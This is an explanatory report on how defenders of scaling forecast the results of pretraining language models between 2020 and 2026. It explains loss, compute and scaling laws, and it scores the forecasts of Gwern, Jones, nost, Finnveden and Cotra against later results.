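# What Defenders of Scaling Forecast from Pretraining, and What Happened, 2020 to 2026

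## What pretraining is and what a forecast about it can claim

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In this stage, a neural network learns to predict what comes next at every point in a huge body of text. In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model far larger than its predecessor. GPT-3 could translate or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Some researchers and writers concluded that using the same method at larger scale would keep bringing new abilities, and might even lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They published forecasts, some with dates and numbers. Those forecasts have to be sorted by what they claim before they can be checked,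 because "scaling works" can mean that prediction keeps improving, that useful abilities come with better prediction, or that AGI needs nothing else.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training begins with random parameters. In the procedure that *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes, the model reads a sequence of text and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A formula scores how badly those probabilities matched the real text, and an algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the real text more likely. No one has to label the text, because the right answer at each step is the token that actually comes next. After training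 on billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model.

The score is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token and average the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

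Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.40 has a loss of −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.5, which means the model's uncertainty is equivalent, on average, to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy". With base-2 logarithms, the loss in this example is 1.32 bits.

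Loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss and be good at quite different things. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.40 has a loss of 0.92, and so does one that gives half of them 0.80 and the other half 0.20.

A loss figure also means little unless readers know what text it was measured on. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and the figure changes with the choice of text and the way it is cut into tokens. When OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, it used one fixed set of code from its own codebase, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes. Loss cannot fall to zero, because part of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen,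 Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four limits that OpenAI acknowledged, including this unknown floor and the gap between loss and any practical test of what a model can do.

### Compute and orders of magnitude

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

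$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin, which *ScAn-Bench* (2026) spells out. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the adjustments takes about twice as many again.

GPT-3, for example, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, according to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that became a central text for believers in scaling. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), gives this as 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations in all. Dividing that total by six times the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion tokens of training text.

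The formula is rough. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12 to 20 percent higher for Meta's Llama 2 models. Errors of that size hardly matter here, because arguments about scaling concern orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute, which is two orders of magnitude more. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from parameters, data or compute across many orders of magnitude.

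Better methods can substitute for more chips, and "effective compute" counts both. To estimate the gains from better methods, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han paired the public training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained small models on the combinations (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the figures may not hold for large models. Still, a forecast of "a hundred times more compute" could mean chips alone or chips multiplied by gains like these, and the two amounts can be reached years apart.

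### What developers add after pretraining

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that responds to a quiz question with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions in its training text mostly appear in lists. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make such a model useful.

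In instruction tuning, the simplest part of post-training, developers show the model written instructions with good responses and train it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how developers train a second model, the reward model, on those preferences, and then adjust the language model step by step toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can be wrong, and may give an answer a high score because it is padded or flattering.

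Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces that judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, the program checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an improvement on RLHF because it needs no human feedback. It also takes more compute per token than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two extra forward passes for each token of an attempt, which raises the total from six operations per parameter to about ten.

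The last addition comes when someone uses the finished model. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation on a hard question without changing the model's parameters. This computation is called "inference compute". The research group Epoch AI notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that it is hard to assign credit among heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning, because all three arrived within the same few months in 2024.

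### Three claims that people run together

Forecasts about pretraining make one or more of these claims:

1. The loss claim: loss keeps falling predictably as pretraining grows.
2. The ability claim: lower loss brings new and more general abilities.
3. The sufficiency claim: pretraining at enough scale produces general intelligence with no other major ingredient.

An argument about what remains to be learned connects the first to the second. Gwern describes a model that starts by guessing characters at random, with a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common lowers that to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits. The argument is that the remaining gap must come from harder material, such as cause and effect, what a character in a story knows, and whether someone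 who died ten sentences ago is still dead, so a model can close the gap only by learning those things.

This might not help much in practice, judging by Gwern's own numbers. Always getting "he" and "she" right, rather than guessing at random, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. If understanding depends on reductions that small, each further reduction may be where the intelligence is, as Gwern proposed, or it may require more compute than anyone can buy.

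In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nost broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps: loss will keep falling with more compute and data; it could fall to its minimum; a model at that minimum would have a large share of all human abilities; and models get smarter fast enough along the way to matter. Nost accepted the first three and rejected the last. Falling loss matters if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes one order of magnitude more compute, but not if it takes a hundred. So the loss claim can be true while the ability claim is false at any scale that people can reach. For the same reason, no result could count against the sufficiency claim unless the claim sets some limit on "enough scale".

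Part of the evidence in that post was a comparison of GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller. After a little task-specific training, BERT-Large did about as well on most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper as GPT-3 did from prompts alone. To nost, this meant either that GPT-3 was much smarter than the tests could show or that the extra size had added very little. The comparison doesn't settle which is right, because the two models were tested under different conditions. But it does show how hard it is to measure a base model's ability. A larger model may score better because it is better at the task or because it is better at identifying which task the prompt calls for.

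Almost nobody made the claim about abilities quantitative. Gwern asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of." When OpenAI published its loss curve six years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, in a remark quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Loss does have some forecasting value. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he is referring to overall strength. A forecast that larger models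 will do new things is much more likely to come true than a forecast that a model of a given size will do a particular thing, so it deserves less credit when it does.

The ability claim can also be true when the sufficiency claim is false. Each larger run might add knowledge and skill but still leave out something general intelligence needs, such as the capacity to pursue a goal over days of work, which a later stage would then have to supply. Several defenders of scaling expected roughly this. Asked whether GPT was part of AGI, Gwern replied, "Not the whole picture, but a big part", and imagined a text-trained model as the backbone of an agent that learns by reinforcement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly describes the other methods in modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very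 large body of data.

### Keeping score

Abilities can also rise while loss stands still, and this is where a careless scorer would go wrong. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, lists loss next to a capability index that combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
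| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three but scores between the other two. The pattern extends beyond one company. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. With base-model loss held constant, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar merged scale, rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall.

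A forecast therefore gets separate marks for the result it named, the date and the means. In an invented example, someone writes in 2021 that a pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-3's will let a model pass a certain mathematics exam by the end of 2024. A model passes in 2025, after a run twenty times the size of GPT-3's and a great deal of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The forecaster was right about the result, up to a year too early on the date and wrong about the means. If nobody ever trains the run that a forecast depends on, its means are untested rather than wrong. A forecast that names no means gets no mark for means. A forecast of AGI is judged by the forecaster's own definition, if they gave one.

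The mark for means will sometimes require judgment, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. On that view, a success after reinforcement learning still depends heavily on pretraining, so it supports a forecast that pretraining would be the foundation, but not a forecast that pretraining would be enough.

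In this report, a defender of scaling is anyone who publicly expected larger pretraining runs to produce general abilities. This includes Gwern, as well as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, whom Gwern named in 2020 as the believers inside OpenAI. Defenders need not hold the sufficiency claim, and Gwern did not. The definition excludes the blogger nost, despite nost's agreement that loss would keep falling, and people who expected AGI soon by a route in which pretraining played no large part.

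## 2020: the scaling laws and the first forecasts drawn from GPT-3

The forecasts of 2020 rested on a measurement. In January of that year, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues at the company published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many Transformers, the network design that all the GPT models use. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, and the amount of web text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. On logarithmic axes the losses lay close to straight lines. The line for compute was

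$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_c \approx 3.1 \times 10^8 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, spent on the best model size for that budget. Parameters and data followed laws of the same form, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A long thin network and a short wide one with the same number of parameters ended up within a few percent of each other.

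### What an exponent of 0.05 buys

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. A hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 21 percent, and a thousandfold increase by 29 percent. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times. The law therefore supports both optimism, because the trend has held, and pessimism, because each further cut in loss takes so much more compute.

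The formula has no floor, although real text is partly unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes the law with one:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and the floor $L_\infty$ is 1.0. If ten times the compute removes 11 percent of the part above the floor, the loss falls to 1.89, a drop of only 5.5 percent. A drop that looks small may therefore be a good share of the loss that can still be removed. Kaplan's team similarly suggested that even a small step toward the floor could significantly improve what a model can do.

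The team also worked out where its own formulas had to fail. It advised spending ten times the compute on a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much text. With text growing that slowly, the law for data allows the loss to fall only as $C^{-0.03}$, while the law for compute predicts that it falls as $C^{-0.05}$. The two curves meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the compute and parameter figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The team conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. Within months, GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute. Later developers went far beyond it, and loss was still falling between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so progress in prediction did not end at the meeting point.

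*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* makes no forecast about abilities. It leaves open whether lower loss leads to better results on useful tasks, and compares loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without revealing which technologies are behind it.

### GPT-3 as the first test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* credits Kaplan and McCandlish, in its list of contributions, with predicting before the GPT-3 run that a giant language model would keep improving. OpenAI trained eight models for the paper, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. Loss stayed close to the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the January formula gives a loss of 1.76, and OpenAI's curve fitted to the new models gives 1.73. Such close agreement is partly luck, since the training text had changed, but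 the claim about loss had passed its first test, by the method its authors had proposed.

GPT-3 surprised observers by learning from examples in the prompt. Researchers usually taught a language model a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could write 10 to 100 solved examples, add an unsolved one and let the model continue the text. The model's parameters did not change. OpenAI called this "few-shot" learning.

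The clearest figures are for arithmetic. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved half of the two-digit additions and less than a tenth of anything harder. Memorisation explains little of this, because when OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test, it found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from a mistake in calculation, failing to carry a 1.

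Examples helped with invented tasks too. When asked to restore words with stray punctuation between the letters, GPT-3 succeeded 8 percent of the time from an instruction alone, 45 percent after one example and 67 percent after a hundred. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls the new behaviour surprising and notes that it was mostly absent in GPT-2, a model over a hundred times smaller. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that these abilities came just from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

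GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, also went against a recent argument that scaling was yielding diminishing returns. Doubling the size of the record-holding model had gained only 1.5 points on the test, and some researchers had concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without examples in the prompt and 86 percent with them, up from the previous record of 68 percent.

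GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. OpenAI was also unsure whether the examples in a few-shot prompt taught the model a new task or only helped it recognise one it had already learned in training.

### Gwern's forecasts

*The Scaling Hypothesis* presented GPT-3 as evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" as people train ever larger networks. Gwern admitted expecting worse, because other large models had suggested that returns were starting to shrink and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 passed that size with no visible change in the scaling curve.

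The essay contains four forecasts specific enough to score:

1. *Models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful.* Gwern put the cost at perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Models of that size existed within a year, but they were mixtures of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Gwern had already ruled these out as not comparable with GPT-3, whose parameters all work on every token. Models of GPT-3's kind were still about GPT-3's size. In 2022 DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, which removed much of the reason to build a GPT-3 with trillions of parameters. Gwern was right that scaling would continue to pay, but parameters turned out to be a poor measure of it.

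2. *WinoGrande would fall by 10 trillion parameters.* WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, using common sense. GPT-3 scored 77.7 percent with examples, the best specially trained model 84.6 percent and people 94.0 percent. Gwern was judging the trend by eye. To match people at 10 trillion parameters, the score had to rise by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in size. OpenAI reported 87.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 but did not publish its parameter count. If "fall" meant beating the best system of 2020, the forecast came true. If it meant matching people, GPT-4 fell short, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how far short of 10 trillion parameters it was.

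3. *Someone would train a model with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.* GPT-4, released in March 2023, was roughly a hundred times larger than GPT-3 in compute. Gwern gave no date, so this counts as correct at the lower end of the range.

4. *An arms race was unlikely.* Gwern thought that Google and DeepMind had the chips and the money but did not believe in scaling. This looked right at first. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, no comparable model had exceeded even 17 billion parameters. By the spring of 2022, though, several organisations had trained their own equivalents of GPT-3, and Google Brain and DeepMind had made scaling a priority. The essay now carries an editor's note from October 2025 that answers its question about an arms race with "Roughly, yes."

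A forecast of loss is harder to score. Gwern calculated that a "GPT-4" with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of about 1.24. For the actual hundredfold increase, the same formula gives 1.39. OpenAI measured the losses it published in 2026 on its own code, so they cannot show whether either number was right.

The essay's reasoning about loss also contains a mistake. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. But the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25 percent. Even that figure is rough, because the two losses were measured on different text. The power law gives a similar answer, since GPT-3 used something like a hundred times GPT-2's compute, which should cut the loss by about a fifth. Halving the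 loss would have taken a million times GPT-2's compute.

The correction helps Gwern's case. Gwern asked what another 30 percent fall in loss might bring, if a 50 percent fall had brought so much. In the correct units, a fall of about 25 percent had been enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, and the next thousandfold increase in compute was predicted to bring a slightly larger fall. The size of the fall doesn't show which abilities would come, and Gwern didn't claim to know.

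### Whether Gwern thought pretraining was enough

The strong scaling hypothesis is about neural networks in general, so it differs from the sufficiency claim, though the two can sound alike. Gwern's evidence for the hypothesis included systems that learned Go and the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning. Gwern claimed less about GPT, as the essay's "big part" remark shows. The agent Gwern imagined needed a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, video and robotics data as well as text, and practice on thousands of tasks, so Gwern did not expect pretraining on text to be enough.

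One passage comes closer to the sufficiency claim. Gwern argued that if a model could predict text as well as people do, it would be hard to deny that it understood everything they do, and it could replace them in any job that consists of writing text. Assuming that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's, Gwern estimated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, someone could train such a model by about 2027. If efficiency alone improved, the cost would drop to about $1 billion by 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the growth in compute to break down soon.

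One version of the sufficiency claim therefore specified an amount of compute, but no developer has come near that amount, so it remains untested. Gwern also listed ways the claim could fail. For example, there might not be enough text in the world to teach the subtlest patterns, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

OpenAI's researchers were more doubtful in print. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, whose authors include the scaling advocates Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, makes the case for larger models but also warns that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". Its reasons are that the training objective gives every token equal weight, that a useful assistant has to pursue goals rather than only predict, and that a model trained on text has no experience of the physical world. It proposes learning the objective from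 people, using reinforcement learning and adding images. Developers went on to use all three, which include the main ingredients of post-training.

### Jones's hundredfold projects

Gwern and the machine learning researcher Andy Jones agreed that much larger models were affordable, but Jones expected companies to build them quickly. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted in late July 2020, Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people could already build transformative AI but have not realised it, until someone notices and builds a system far more capable than anyone expected. Jones argued that GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value, and that it would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

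Nine months later, nobody had announced a run close to that size. Google had trained a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but it was again a mixture of experts and used far less than a hundred times the compute. By then Jones called the post "shrill". The hundredfold run eventually came from OpenAI, about 32 months after the forecast.

Jones predicted the result correctly but got the date and the companies wrong. Gwern's view, that the chips were available but conviction was lacking, described the first year better, while Jones's better described what came after. Jones misjudged how fast large organisations change their minds. A correct claim about loss is a poor guide to dates because scaling laws predict the loss for a given amount of compute, but not when anyone will pay for it.

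### An objection from someone who accepted the curves

nost, writing in July 2021, had no quarrel with the scaling laws, or with the idea that a model with the lowest possible loss would have most human abilities. Predicting a textbook on advanced mathematics perfectly requires knowing the mathematics, and predicting a debate among leading economists requires reproducing each one's thinking. Nost's disagreement was with the last step of the enthusiasts' argument, that models would get smarter fast enough to matter. The support for it came down to one comparison: GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2.

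Nost objected to how people had made that comparison. A prompt can fail to bring out an ability that a model has, which makes all models look worse than they are. Larger models are also better at inferring the intended task from a prompt, which makes the gain from scale look bigger than it is. Nost preferred to train the model briefly on the task, much as a researcher puts food at the end of a maze to find out what a mouse can learn. The blogger janus had found that adding solved examples to a prompt didn't help when the prompt already described the task clearly enough. If so, some of what Gwern saw as learning to learn was only the model working out which task it had been given.

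The arithmetic results are hard to explain in this way. A model that gets half of its two-digit sums right has clearly recognised that it should add, so a larger model that gets all of them right, and most three-digit sums as well, has become better at adding. Nost could also have replied that scale mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have, making them more reliable without adding new ones. The improvement from half to all of the two-digit sums fits that description, but the improvement from under a tenth to 80 percent on three-digit sums fits it less well. It fits only if any success at all counts as having the ability, and almost no ability could be new under that definition.

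Nost forecast that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3, and might one day be parts of an AGI, a role close to the one Gwern saw for them. But they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their abstract reasoning would improve but stay weak compared with their other abilities, and it would have little effect. When nost posted the draft in November 2021, nost no longer fully endorsed all of it. Nost had added that a new tuning method let GPT models match BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests, but knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

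The forecast of impact was correct. The forecast about reasoning did not hold for the systems developers eventually built, which became strong at mathematics and programming. But nost was writing about what larger pretraining runs would do, and those systems were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their success is therefore weaker evidence against nost than it first appears.

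## 2020 to 2022: forecasts of benchmark scores and AGI dates

Nost disagreed with the enthusiasts about how much smarter a model gets with each tenfold increase in compute. Between 2020 and 2022, several people tried to quantify this. Some extrapolated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Others estimated the year in which AI would transform the economy, or described what they expected to happen each year.

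### From loss to scores to dollars

The most careful attempt to forecast benchmark scores is Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden estimated, in three steps, how much it would cost to train a GPT-3-like model that scored nearly perfectly on the tests in the GPT-3 paper.

The first step related scores to loss. OpenAI had published results for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each score, so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1:

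$$s = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

On a four-choice test with a maximum of 95 percent, for example, an accuracy of 60 percent becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 0.5. Finnveden then plotted the scores against each model's loss and extended the trend with both a straight line and an S-curve that flattens near the top. Finnveden thought the S-curve was the better central guess, though more likely to be too low than too high.

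Plotting against model size would have been simpler but misleading. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed according to the scaling laws of the time. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a line fitted to model size would understate how much a larger model improves when it has enough text.

In the second step, Finnveden estimated the compute needed to reach each loss, using formulas from Kaplan's team. Their law for compute had to fail at around a trillion parameters, so he used their more pessimistic law for parameters and data, and found the combination of the two that reached each loss with the least compute. The third step converted compute into dollars, at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. At that price, $1 billion bought almost 800 times GPT-3's training compute.

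Finnveden thought near-perfect benchmark scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, and would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times had been enough. Finnveden thought 10,000 times might be enough, and that 100,000 to 1 million times more likely than not would be. An increase that large would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion in 2020, but better software and cheaper chips might cut the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect scores to be more than good enough for customer service, scheduling and routine coding, but probably not for most of the work in the economy.

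Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, gave the extrapolation its first test in April 2022. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added the model's scores to the old graph. PaLM scored above the trend on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, and matched it on common sense and reading. It scored below the trend on answering factual questions, finishing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. Its average was almost exactly on the trend. Finnveden was less impressed than a defender of scaling might have been, because two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on the methods of 2020.

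A year later Finnveden added GPT-4, for which OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the tests. GPT-4 beat the trend on school science questions and fell below it on WinoGrande and on a test that mixes reading with arithmetic, but the average was again about what the trend predicted. The forecast set no date, but it did well on both the scores and the method, since both developers had reached those scores mainly by pretraining larger models. Finnveden was also right not to worry much about running out of text. The largest public collection held a little over a trillion tokens in 2020, and Finnveden guessed that developers could find at least ten times as much. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

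*Predictions for GPT-N*, written within months of GPT-3, forecast benchmark scores directly from model size, without first predicting loss. It covered 63 benchmark results and judged most of the trends by eye. About half seemed to be levelling off, including translation and HellaSwag, which tests choosing the sensible ending to a short description. The rest, including trivia questions, arithmetic and the ARC science questions, seemed likely to keep rising.

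ARC did rise, from 51 percent for GPT-3 to 96 percent for GPT-4. But HellaSwag also rose, from 79 to 95 percent, which is about human level, so it had not levelled off. Scores on some other tests, such as LAMBADA, did level off, but this was uninformative because GPT-3 had little left to gain on them. The post was strictly about adding parameters, and GPT-4 was also trained on much more text. But this is a weakness of forecasting from parameter count, since nobody had a reason to keep the amount of text fixed.

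### What forecasters expected without the curves

A 2021 contest gives a baseline for these efforts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had the forecasting company Hypermind ask its forecasters how well AI would do on several benchmarks by the end of June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9 percent, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

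| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Minerva (Google) |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Chinchilla (DeepMind) |

Both results were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely. However, the forecasters slightly overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool a classifier.

Minerva's MATH result depended on more than scale. Minerva was a version of PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but solved only 8.8 percent of the problems, less than the forecasters expected. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, and had it write out its working, which raised the score to 33.6 percent. The rest of the gain came from having the model write dozens of solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

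The smallest Minerva is further evidence of this. With 8 billion parameters and one attempt per problem, it solved 14.1 percent, beating a PaLM almost seventy times its size. Minerva used no reinforcement learning. Its extra training was still next-token prediction, on better chosen text, and the voting was an early use of inference compute. Minerva therefore supports the view that a large pretrained model is good to build on, but it is poor evidence that a larger training run on ordinary web text would have beaten the forecast.

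Scale better explains the progress on MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, had already scored 60 percent, a little above the forecast. Chinchilla then scored 7.5 points higher using the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training text.

### From training compute to a year

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to when AI will change the world, a question Ajeya Cotra addressed directly in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk, and posted the report that September with a warning that its numbers could still change. The report, usually known as "biological anchors", forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster,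 so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

The argument, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out in diagrams, has two halves. One estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The other estimates when somebody could afford it. For the first half Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into making one. There are several ways to count, so Cotra gave each a weight:

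| What the estimate is based on | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | about 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | about 10³² | 15% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback within minutes to days | about 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback within weeks to decades | about 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | about 10³³ | 10% |
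| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | about 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10 percent went to the possibility that all of these are too low.

Cotra describes feedback in terms of "effective horizon length", the amount of data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change improved it. This is one token for GPT-3, but it might be weeks of work for a model learning to run a research project. Training requires many such trials, so the compute needed grows in proportion to the horizon length. Cotra called horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

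Cotra gave only 15 percent to the short-feedback row, which is the relevant one if predicting text is enough. Most of the weight went to training quite unlike next-token prediction. Cotra expected progress to come from compute, but was closer to rejecting the claim that pretraining is enough than to making it.

For the second half of the argument, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Together these assumptions gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 18 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, while the conservative inputs gave 2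 percent and the aggressive ones 45 percent.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, finds that most of Cotra's model has held up. Spending and chip prices were close to the forecast, and progress has continued to follow compute. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30 percent a year, relying mainly on a paper about image classifiers, and had said that this part of the model had the least research behind it. Later data pointed to about 200 percent a year. Together with smaller underestimates, this error led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

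The middle row of the table needs about eleven orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take 20 years to reach that level, and growth of 10.7-fold would take 11. Cotra's median was later than 2040 because the model slowed the growth of spending and because some of the other rows need far more compute. The 200 percent figure is uncertain. If the gains from data and recipes in Patel and Han's small experiments multiply, they imply about 90 percent a year, which would still be three times what Cotra assumed.

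Cotra's forecast of 2050 has not been proved wrong. The economy is not doubling every two and a half years, so by Cotra's own definition the event has not happened. Astral Codex Ten calls the date twenty years too late, but only by comparison with what forecasters now expect. The forecast's inputs can be scored today, and one of them was badly off.

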